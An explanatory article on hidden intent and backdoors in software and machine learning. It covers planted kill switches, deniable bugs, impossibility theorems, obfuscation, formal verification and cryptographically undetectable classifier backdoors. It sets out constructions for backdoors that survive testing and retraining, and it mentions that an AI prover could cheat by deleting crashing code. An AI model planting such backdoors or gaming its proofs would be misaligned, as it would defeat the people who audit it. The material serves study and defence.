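# Hidden intent in complex software and machine learning systems

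## What it means for a system to carry a hidden intent

A computer system carries a hidden intent when it serves a purpose that its users, its reviewers or some of its builders do not know about. The purpose may belong to a programmer with a grudge against an employer, a supplier who wants access to customers' networks, or an intruder who altered the code before it reached users. Complexity makes such a purpose easier to hide, because when a program or neural network grows too large to check in full, people take most of its behaviour on trust, and one of its makers can add something that the others never see.

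"Hacking the system" can mean two things. A person may plant a purpose while building the system, for instance by adding a password that always works. Or an outsider may study the finished system and exploit behaviour that nobody designed, such as the way a program misbehaves when it receives a name longer than the space reserved for it. In *Backdoors* (2018), Thomas and Francillon observe that exploiting an ordinary flaw drives a program into a state its designers never intended, whereas a planted backdoor is essentially normal functionality and therefore much harder to detect. A programmer can also combine the two by leaving a flaw in place on purpose and exploiting it later.

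### Terms

A system's specification is a formal or informal statement of what it should do. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that run. A neural network also has source code, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training rather than written by hand.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately put into a system and that stays dormant until a particular condition occurs. The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates it, and the payload is what the system then does. The US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025) describes a simple example. Davis Lu, a developer at a company in Ohio, lost responsibilities and system access in a 2018 reorganisation and began to sabotage the company's network.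 One piece of his code was named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of user accounts. It was triggered when his own account was disabled, and its payload locked out every other user. The code ran on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of people around the world.

Backdoors in machine learning have the same parts. In its glossary of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that returns the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture contains a square of white pixels. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, since a common one would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

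How much investigators can learn depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and look at the outputs, as most customers of an online language model do. With white-box access, they can also inspect the code or the weights. NIST defines these terms for attackers and describes a range of intermediate cases, such as knowing a model's weights but not its training data. The same distinctions apply to people looking for backdoors.

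### Whose intent it is

Lu was an insider, meaning he had legitimate access, and the hidden intent was his own. His employer and fellow developers were among those who did not know about it.

A manufacturer may know no more than its customers about a backdoor that an outside supplier or an intruder added. Thomas and Francillon mention device makers who combined their own firmware, the built-in software of a device, with third-party software and so shipped backdoors without knowing it. The intent then belongs to someone the buyer may never have heard of. A backdoor can also come from the tools used to build software. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a backdoor absent from the source code. In machine learning, an attacker can use data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the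 attacker wants. This can also happen during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

Training can give a language model unwanted tendencies that nobody planted, so no person's intent lies behind them. When researchers still speak of the model's intent, they mean that its actions consistently lead towards the same result across many situations, but this use of the word is disputed.

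The case for describing a system as having intent is practical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which is the best way to predict how some systems behave. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends its vocabulary on the same grounds. An observer who infers a goal from the first half of an agent's run can predict the second half far better than one who doesn't. The study makes no claim about mental states, and it concedes that even a model's written reasoning often doesn't show whether the model did something intentionally.

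Objections to the shorthand concern how stable the supposed states are and what would count as evidence for them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often helpful, but argues that a language model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Changing the prompt can change them, and a model readily treats the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reserves the word "deception" for cases where an agent misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts, and urges caution with the term when researchers cannot establish both by experiment. Even whether a model means anything by its words is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Montemayor's argument that GPT-3, an early large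 language model, had no communicative intentions because it lacked communicative goals and could not take part in joint activity. Attah replies that language models may have such intentions in a weak sense, as "degrees of freedom within a system of choices".

Predicting and controlling a model's behaviour does not require answering the philosophical question. Attributing a goal to the model is useful if a tendency persists when the wording, the role and the setting change, because the goal can then be used to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. "Intent" is the wrong word for a tendency that disappears when someone rephrases the prompt. Either way, an investigator of this third kind of behaviour has to study the behaviour itself, because there is no culprit to question or plan to uncover.

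### Planted flaws that look like mistakes

An insider or intruder did intend something, but the intent may not be evident from the code. Thomas and Francillon analyse this by modelling a system as a finite state machine, which is a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. They compare four versions of the machine: the one the developer has in mind, the actual system, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the program apart. They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that gives access to otherwise privileged functionality or information. It has an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state that the payload leads to. It exists at least partly in the developer's version and in the actual system, but is missing from the version the user expects.

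This definition is narrower than the common use of the word. Lu's code gave nobody extra privileges, and neither does the white square in NIST's example. The paper's treatment of evidence, which depends on the step from trigger to payload, still applies to the wider use.

| Classification | Step from trigger to payload | In the developer's version | In the actual system | In the user's expectation |
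|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Explicit in the code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Looks like a bug | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | Looks like a bug | No | Yes | No |

A backdoor written as an explicit step in the code is hard to explain as a mistake. One D-Link router let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a fixed string that, read backwards, contains the words "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". But a backdoor can also take the form of a buffer overflow, a flaw in which an input longer than its reserved memory overwrites neighbouring data and can redirect the program. Programmers often make this mistake by accident, and one who makes it deliberately produces the same code. Thomas and Francillon conclude that a deniable backdoor is technically indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability.

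Evidence of intent then has to come from outside the code. In 2003 someone tried to add two lines to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The lines appeared to check whether a caller had administrator rights. But they used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in the C language, instead of the double one needed for a check, so they granted the rights. Read alone, the change could pass for a typing error, but its provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was made, ruled that out because someone had subverted the revision control system, which tracks every change to the code. Thomas and Francillon list further clues, such as a fragment that only raises a user's privileges and never runs in normal operation. They admit that all such reasoning relies on human intuition and does not amount to proof.

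None of the eleven real-world backdoors in the study was deniable. This is weak evidence that deniable backdoors are rare, because a well-made one would be recorded as an ordinary bug. The study's one deniable example came from two researchers, Andriesse and Bos, who modified the web server Nginx so that a malformed request activated hidden code through what looked like a programming error. Even this backdoor was only partly disguised, because the hidden code looked deliberate once found.

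### What complexity contributes

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that security mechanisms should be kept simple. Errors that open an unwanted path into a system go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try improper paths. Someone therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which works only if the design is small and simple. The argument is even stronger when someone has deliberately hidden the path.

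Testing seems to offer a way round inspection, but the number of possible inputs defeats it. Suppose that each message to a program contains a 64-bit field, say an identification number, and that the program behaves correctly for every value except one. The field has 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion random values a second for a year makes about 3.15 × 10^16 attempts, and

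3.15 × 10^16 ÷ 1.84 × 10^19 ≈ 0.0017,

which is about 0.17% of the values. Covering the whole range at that speed would take some 585 years. A 32-bit field would take a little over four seconds. A thousand times more hardware would bring the 64-bit search down to about seven months, but the attacker can put it out of reach again by using a longer field, at almost no cost.

A person who reads the source code may not need to search. The program has to compare the field with the special value somewhere, and in the simplest case one line contains both the value and the action that follows. Software can also do this analysis. *SAGE* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2012) describes a Microsoft tool that runs a program on an ordinary input, records the condition at each branch, reverses the conditions one at a time and calculates an input that satisfies the result. The program in the paper's small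 example fails only when x + 3 equals 13. A random 32-bit value of x has one chance in 2^32 of meeting that condition. The tool starts from x = 0, records that x + 3 was not 13, reverses the condition and solves it to get x = 10.

Tests can execute a faulty line many times without using the values that make it fail. In late 2006 a researcher reported a serious flaw in the Windows code for animated cursors, which extensive random testing had missed. Given an arbitrary valid cursor file and no information about the format, SAGE produced a file that exposed the flaw after 7,706 tests and less than eight hours on one processor core. More recently, PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported on a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that handles video in nearly every browser and phone. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose model Claude Mythos Preview supplied the fix, automated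 tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem.

Testing fails when the trigger is rare, even if the code states it plainly. Inspection isn't affected by how rare the trigger is, but it fails when there is too much to read or the meaning is obscure. Godefroid and colleagues note that a single analysed run of Excel involves nearly a billion machine instructions, that a large program has an enormous number of paths, and that their tool cannot solve every condition exactly. Model weights are also hard to inspect because they contain no line of code that checks for the trigger.

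A program also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, each with its own makers, and a reviewer of the source code does not see what these layers add. With so many contributors, nobody knows the whole system, and flaws can survive for a very long time. Anthropic says that many of the flaws its model found in major operating systems and browsers were ten or twenty years old. According to its public dashboard, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629. AI has made inspection much easier, but how many of these flaws, if any, somebody planted cannot be determined from the total.

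Finally, some behaviour comes from the interaction of parts and belongs to no single part. A complex adaptive system, such as traffic, a market or an ecosystem, consists of many components that respond to one another and to their surroundings. The behaviour of the whole is hard to reduce to the behaviour of the parts, and feedback can defeat attempts at control. For example, when a city builds roads to relieve congestion, the roads can attract more drivers and make congestion worse. Such systems can also pursue something like a goal that no component has. An ant colony finds food and protects its nest, although each ant follows simple rules. Neural networks are arguably complex adaptive systems too. They often show new kinds of behaviour as developers enlarge them, and they often learn several copies of the same function, so changing one part may not change the behaviour.

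The analogy has weak points. Individual drivers and animals adapt, but individual artificial neurons do not, although groups of neurons might and a network's users certainly do. If "complex" means hard to understand, it is nearly true by definition that complex systems are hard to control. Most of the familiar examples also describe a single attempt at control, whereas engineers can try repeatedly and learn from each failure. The analogy gives good reason to doubt that checking every part of a network amounts to checking the whole network, but it is much weaker support for the idea that a network will develop its own goals.

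### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how well complexity hides a purpose. Mathematical proofs set limits on what any method of checking can achieve under stated assumptions, but they don't show how often anyone exploits those limits. Working demonstrations show that an attack on a particular system is possible, whether or not anyone has used it. In controlled tests of reviewers and of language models, experimenters know what they planted and can count how often others find it, though an artificial backdoor may be easier or harder to find than a real one. Cases from systems in use are the only direct record of what people have done, but they include only what someone discovered.

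## What proofs show about finding hidden behaviour in programs

The oldest limit on checking software comes from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what a program does.

### Rice's theorem

No program can read an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. "Behaviour" means the output for each input, including the case where the program runs forever and gives none. This limit applies, for example, to whether a program ever returns confidential data to a caller without a password. It doesn't apply to whether the source code contains the word "joel", because that is a property of the text, which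 a simple search can check.

In symbols, let φ_e be the function that program e computes. It may be undefined for some inputs, because e may never stop on them. Let P be a set of such functions. If at least one program computes a function in P and at least one computes a function outside P, then the set

{ e : φ_e ∈ P }

is undecidable, meaning that no program stops on every e with the correct answer.

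To prove this, suppose that a program R could decide the question. Let ⊥ be the function with no output for any input, which a program that loops forever computes. Assume that ⊥ lies outside P. (If it lies inside, use the functions outside P instead and reverse R's answers.) Choose a program a whose function is in P. Then take any program e and any input x, and write a new program q that does the following with its own input y:

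1. It runs e on x and discards the result.
2. If that run stops, it runs a on y and returns the output.

If e stops on x, then q computes the same function as a, so φ_q is in P. If e never stops on x, then q never reaches its second step, so φ_q = ⊥, which is outside P. R's answer about q would therefore reveal whether e stops on x. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every e and x, so R cannot exist.

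The program q is structured like a backdoor, in which a is the payload and the trigger is e finishing its run. Suppose e searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, holds that there is no such number. A reviewer could understand every line of q and still have to settle the conjecture to know whether the payload ever runs.

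### Cohen's virus

Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can detect every virus without error:

1. Suppose that a detector D reads any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
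2. Write a program P that contains a copy of D and applies it to P's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", P stops without infecting anything.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs.

When D classifies P as a virus, P never infects anything, and when D classifies P as not a virus, P does infect. Either way, D is wrong, which contradicts the first step. Turing's proof has the same form, with stopping in place of infection.

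The owner of D could add a special rule for P, but someone could then build another program around the improved detector. Cohen's argument yields a different counterexample for each detector. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs it with a stronger result, the existence of undetectable viruses. David Chess and Steve White described one in 2000. Their virus rewrites part of itself as it spreads, so it is a family of programs, and every detector for that family gives a wrong answer about some program.

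These results rule out only a perfect detector. A scanner that flags every program containing a copy of the scanner would catch P, but it would also raise some false alarms. Experiments are needed to measure how often a scanner errs on programs that people actually write.

### Exploitation as unintended programming

Rice and Cohen considered what a program does when it runs as written. An attacker can also push a running program into a state its author never considered. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien describes the author's design as an intended finite state machine. The program imitates this machine on a real computer, which has far more states. Some of these correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

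A program in a weird state may keep running, applying its ordinary steps to data they were not written for. The attacker's inputs determine which steps run, so they act as instructions for a new computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for that machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. The term "weird machine" is older than this definition, and *What are Weird Machines?* traces it to a talk that presented exploitation as finding and programming such a machine inside the target.

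Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a 32-bit password and a 32-bit secret. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns its secret and then deletes the pair. An attacker should be able to do no better than guess among the 2^32 possible passwords. Dullien then allows the attacker to flip one bit of memory, once, while the server is running.

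One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record uses three memory cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The attacker first adds and deletes a few pairs to arrange the memory as follows, with the victim's record in cells 9 to 11.

| Cell | Normal reading | Reading after the bit flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Next record is at 6 | Next record is at 7 |
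| 6 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Address of next record | Secret |
| 9 | Victim's password | Address of next record |
| 10 | Victim's secret | Not part of this record |

The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker flips the last bit of cell 5, which changes 6 (binary 110) to 7 (binary 111). The server now reads the next record one cell too late.
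2. The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The attacker chose this number earlier as a secret and so knows it. The server finds a match, returns the contents of cell 8 and deletes the misaligned record.
3. To delete a record, the server writes the address of the next free space, which is 12, into the record's third cell. Here that is cell 9, so 12 replaces the victim's password.
4. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the victim's secret.

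The source code contains no instruction to change a victim's password. The change comes from a correct deletion routine working on a misaligned record.

Dullien's other version stores the pairs in a plain array and searches it from beginning to end. He proved that the bit flip gives an attacker almost no advantage in this version, because an attacker without it can get the same result by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, a small number compared with the roughly 4.3 billion possible passwords. The proof assumes that the server is secure when its memory is intact and that the attacker cannot alter the seven cells that act as processor registers. Both versions implement the same specification, so a reviewer who only checked their normal behaviour against that specification would find no difference between them.

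An insider can use this to hide a purpose. The program needs only one flaw that can lead to a weird state, and the insider can supply the payload later as input, so people reviewing the source code never see it. It is also hard to tell which flaws are dangerous. Dullien recalls that many specialists thought certain bugs in the Sendmail and Apache servers, and random hardware faults, were useless to attackers until somebody exploited them.

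### Programs written to resist reading

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. Programmers have long done this by renaming variables and tangling the order of steps, which slows readers down but doesn't guarantee that they won't understand the program. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues asked whether perfect obfuscation was possible. They defined it as a "virtual black box", meaning that someone who has the obfuscated code can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice.

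They proved that no method can achieve this for every program. The core of the proof uses two long random numbers, α and β, and two programs:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

D(X) = 1 if program X returns β for the input α, and 0 otherwise

Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give C's code to D as input and get 1. Someone who can only send queries will almost never guess α, so C appears to return 0 every time, and they have no code for C to give to D. They therefore cannot distinguish C from a program that always returns 0, although anyone with the code can. Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one that no method can perfectly obfuscate.

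This result is mildly encouraging for someone reading a program's code, since no tool can hide the workings of every program. But many particular secrets can still be hidden well. A program can store a hash of its trigger, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and compare it with the hash of each input. A reader of the code learns that a special input exists but not what it is. If the programmer also encrypts the payload with a key derived from the trigger, the reader cannot tell what the payload does. The encrypted section is still visible, and that may be reason enough to reject the program.

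Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell which of the two they have:

if |C₀| = |C₁| and C₀(x) = C₁(x) for all x, then iO(C₀) ≈ iO(C₁)

The sign ≈ means that no test that runs in feasible time can tell the two sides apart noticeably better than chance. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate construction in 2013, but its security depended on new and poorly understood assumptions. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

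In 2014 Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass proved that the guarantee for programs that behave identically also covers programs that differ on only a few inputs, provided nobody can feasibly find those inputs. It can therefore cover a clean program and a backdoored copy. Let C₀ be a clean program and C₁ a copy with a single trigger, stored only as a hash. For any number t, let H_t be a program that behaves like C₁ on inputs below t and like C₀ on the rest, with all these programs padded to the same size. If the trigger does not lie between s and t, H_s and H_t behave identically, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who could distinguish the obfuscated C₀ from the obfuscated C₁ could therefore find the trigger by repeatedly halving the range of inputs and keeping the half that contains a detectable difference. A 256-bit trigger would take 256 halvings. Finding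 it would mean reversing the hash, which is infeasible by assumption.

Such a backdoor is undetectable in the cryptographic sense, even to a reader who has the complete code. (Cryptographers have obtained related results for trained classifiers.) The reader can still notice that the program is obfuscated. The constructions were also far too slow for ordinary software when they appeared. A buyer who insists on readable source code avoids this attack, so the theorem matters most where customers accept code they cannot read.

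### From all programs to one program

Cohen's argument shows that every detector misjudges at least one program. These theorems do not imply that nobody can know what a complex program really does, because that would require a single program that defeats every detector and every form of reasoning. For any single program, the question "is this a virus?" has a fixed answer, so either a trivial detector that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" gets it right. The difficulty is knowing which one, and for a particular program a person may be able to prove it.

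Rice's theorem also applies, strictly speaking, only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program that receives no further input must eventually stop or repeat a state, and in principle one could follow it until it does. This is little help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, roughly 10^2466.

A better way around the theorem is to stop requiring an answer about every program. A buyer can ask the supplier for a proof that the program meets its specification and reject any program that comes without one. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, because it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The buyer will reject some safe programs, but never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. This approach, called formal verification, works best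 when programmers write the software with the proof in mind.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal operating system core that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C. The group completed the main proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the binary "correctly implements the behaviour described in its abstract specification and nothing more". Writing B for the set of possible behaviours, the claim is

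B(binary) ⊆ B(specification).

The words "nothing more" matter most for hidden intent. If someone made a change to seL4 like the disguised one attempted in Linux in 2003, the code would grant a privilege that the specification does not allow, and the proof would fail at that point. The proof would fail in the same way if the change were an honest typing error. Verification can therefore rule out a deniable backdoor without anyone having to work out what the programmer intended.

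The proof also covers compilation. The seL4 project checks the output of the compiler and linker with a separate automatic tool, so users don't have to trust either program. This rules out one way a binary can differ from its source code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

The labour required was the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pre-QED* that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, or some 435 lines of C verified per person-year. At that rate, verifying a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

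### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI has sharply reduced the work that such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the start-up Theorem. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

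The project avoided writing specifications by hand. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that passes random data to the library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues explain that the pipeline compiled each library and its harness into one binary, with extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes, and then generated the theorem that this binary never crashes. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. Because a model could cheat by removing any code that might crash, the developers penalised, logged and audited patches.

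The pipeline covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. For each verified harness, the proof shows that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory error or failed internal check. Some harnesses compress the input, decompress the result and fail if it differs from the original. For those, the proof also shows that decompression restores the original data for every input below the limit.

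The theorem nonetheless covers only the calls that the harness makes, in a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It also concerns only crashes, so a library that silently returned a false result when it met a trigger would satisfy it unless the harness checked that result. The project therefore gives strong protection, within those calls, against memory flaws that insiders can pass off as mistakes, but much less against a backdoor written as ordinary program logic.

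### Gaps in the specification

Lim and colleagues built an example in which the proof is correct and the library still has a dangerous bug. Their library opens a block of data, reads portions of it and closes it. The reading function limits each request to the block's total size, when it should limit it to the data that remains. The harness reads only once, starting at the beginning, where the two limits are equal, so the proof succeeds. An ordinary program might read a 64-byte block in portions of 40 bytes. The second read would then start at byte 40 and run 16 bytes past the end, into memory that may hold something else.

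Lim and colleagues' remedy is a harness that makes legal calls in any order. They built such harnesses for 29 of the libraries, raising the average share of a library's functions that the harness used from 22.1% to 89.3%. The resulting theorems are stronger but harder to prove, because the prover has to reason about call sequences of any length. They released the new harnesses as open challenges.

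A specification can also leave out whole components. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data smaller than one gigabyte. In April 2026 the blog's author had Claude attack the program without telling it about the proofs. After some 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own code, but a 156-byte file could crash the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The round-trip theorem does cover the decompressor, but it alone doesn't restrict how the decompressor treats a file that the compressor could never have produced, and an attacker could use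 such a file to trigger hidden behaviour.

Someone can also hide a purpose in the specification. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The real conjecture requires two primes whose sum equals a given even number. Karazoupis's version instead requires that subtracting the even number from the sum gives zero. For whole numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six proof checkers accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement as written is true. In a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 gave the right sum for only one.

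A reader can find this trick by examining one short statement, which is far easier than reading the whole proof. For large software, though, the specification may run to thousands of lines. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the proven properties instead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise argues that AI-written Lean code is important evidence only after some further tests.

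### Trust in the checker and the hardware

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. In July 2026, Lean's checker accepted an invalid proof, something Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had considered virtually impossible because checkers are small and themselves verified. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. Lean accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

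In response, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it consistent under close human supervision, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean's official checker verified the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler or in its runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, could still make con-leche accept a false proof. The developers therefore made a second version in Rust, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both. The concern is realistic, because the test of lean-zip had also exposed a memory flaw in the Lean runtime. Adding 24 to a number near 2^64 wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes for a vastly larger amount of data.

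A proof represents the processor with a mathematical model, which may describe a different machine from the one people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the C library. Leip's team proved a property of a complete program run on x86, the processor family used in most PCs. Their theorem assumes one specific processor and that nothing outside interferes with the program.

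Real hardware can break that last assumption. Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips, lets an attacker flip bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. A program with a correct proof can then enter a weird state, because the proof holds only if memory keeps what the program last wrote. A manufacturer could also add a circuit that the model omits, and no proof about the software would reveal it.

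## What proofs show about hidden behaviour in trained models

Because weights are hard to inspect, a buyer usually judges a neural network by testing it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether any amount of testing or inspection is enough when the company that trained the network is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have arranged for a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, to guarantee approval. It could then charge applicants to learn which change to make.

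A backdoor of this kind consists of two procedures. One trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the classifier puts it in the opposite category. As with programs, the backdoor is undetectable if no feasible test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

### Signatures as triggers

If the buyer has only black-box access, a dishonest trainer can build such a backdoor from digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check that the signature belongs to that message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many others. Software companies sign their updates so that computers can reject forgeries.

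The trainer treats one part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z. In a photograph, z could be the least significant bits of the pixels, which have no visible effect. If the original classifier h outputs either 1 or −1, the altered classifier is

h̃(m, z) = −h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the trainer replaces z with a signature of m. The two classifiers agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester has to forge one to find any difference. Suppose that the signing key consists of 128 random bits. A tester who tries a billion keys a second for 32 years makes about 10^18 guesses, which succeed with probability

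10^18 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^−21,

or about 3 in 10^21. Real signature schemes use longer keys, because there are better attacks than guessing.

An auditor with white-box access might notice the verification procedure, since this construction doesn't disguise it. Even so, the auditor could not feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Blocking known triggers doesn't help either, because the trainer can always create another by signing a different message.

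A backdoor can be made to survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the network's errors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that small changes to single weights do not affect its output. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. A customer would probably become suspicious of a network that learned nothing, but a careful trainer could try to protect only the part that verifies signatures.

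### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result is stronger but covers a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a classifier based on random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is a list of numbers describing the input. Each gᵢ is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and each bᵢ is a random offset. Training leaves these fixed and sets only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine contributes to the total.

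To plant the backdoor, the trainer chooses a secret list of numbers k and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ = 0.1 and gᵢ · k = 3.5, the cosine changes from cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81 to cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the total does too, whatever the trained weights are.

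The doctored gᵢ, viewed as points in a space of many dimensions, lie in thin parallel layers that researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction of k can easily see the layers, but from most other directions the points look like ordinary random numbers. In 2021 Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient way to tell the doctored points from ordinary random ones would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points of a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

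The company runs the agreed program on the agreed data and alters only the random numbers. The bank could therefore demand a cryptographic proof that the company had carried out the training correctly and still receive a backdoored classifier. The bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself or generating them jointly with the company. That works if the bank is only renting computing power, but not if it also relies on the company to design the training procedure.

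Both results depend on unproven assumptions. The signature backdoor requires one-way functions, which are infeasible to reverse, and the random-feature backdoor requires the lattice problems to be hard. If these two assumptions were false, much of modern cryptography would also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for another simple network with one hidden layer, which relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

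In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the random-feature backdoor with two standard Python libraries. The correct key changed the classifier's answer for 87% of inputs, and for 99.8% after they adjusted one parameter, while a random key changed it for about half. Six statistical tests showed no significant difference from a clean model. However, the inputs had at most 128 dimensions, and nobody has shown that the lattice problems are hard at that size. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works but is weak evidence about whether a determined analyst could find it.

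### Certifying that a classifier is robust

Many honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples, inputs that they misclassify after a very small change. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to certify that a finished classifier resists such changes, but undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle. Suppose an ideal training method produced only classifiers that no small change could fool. A dishonest trainer with an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a classifier that a small change fools on every input. This classifier would pass any feasible inspection almost as often as the honest ones would.

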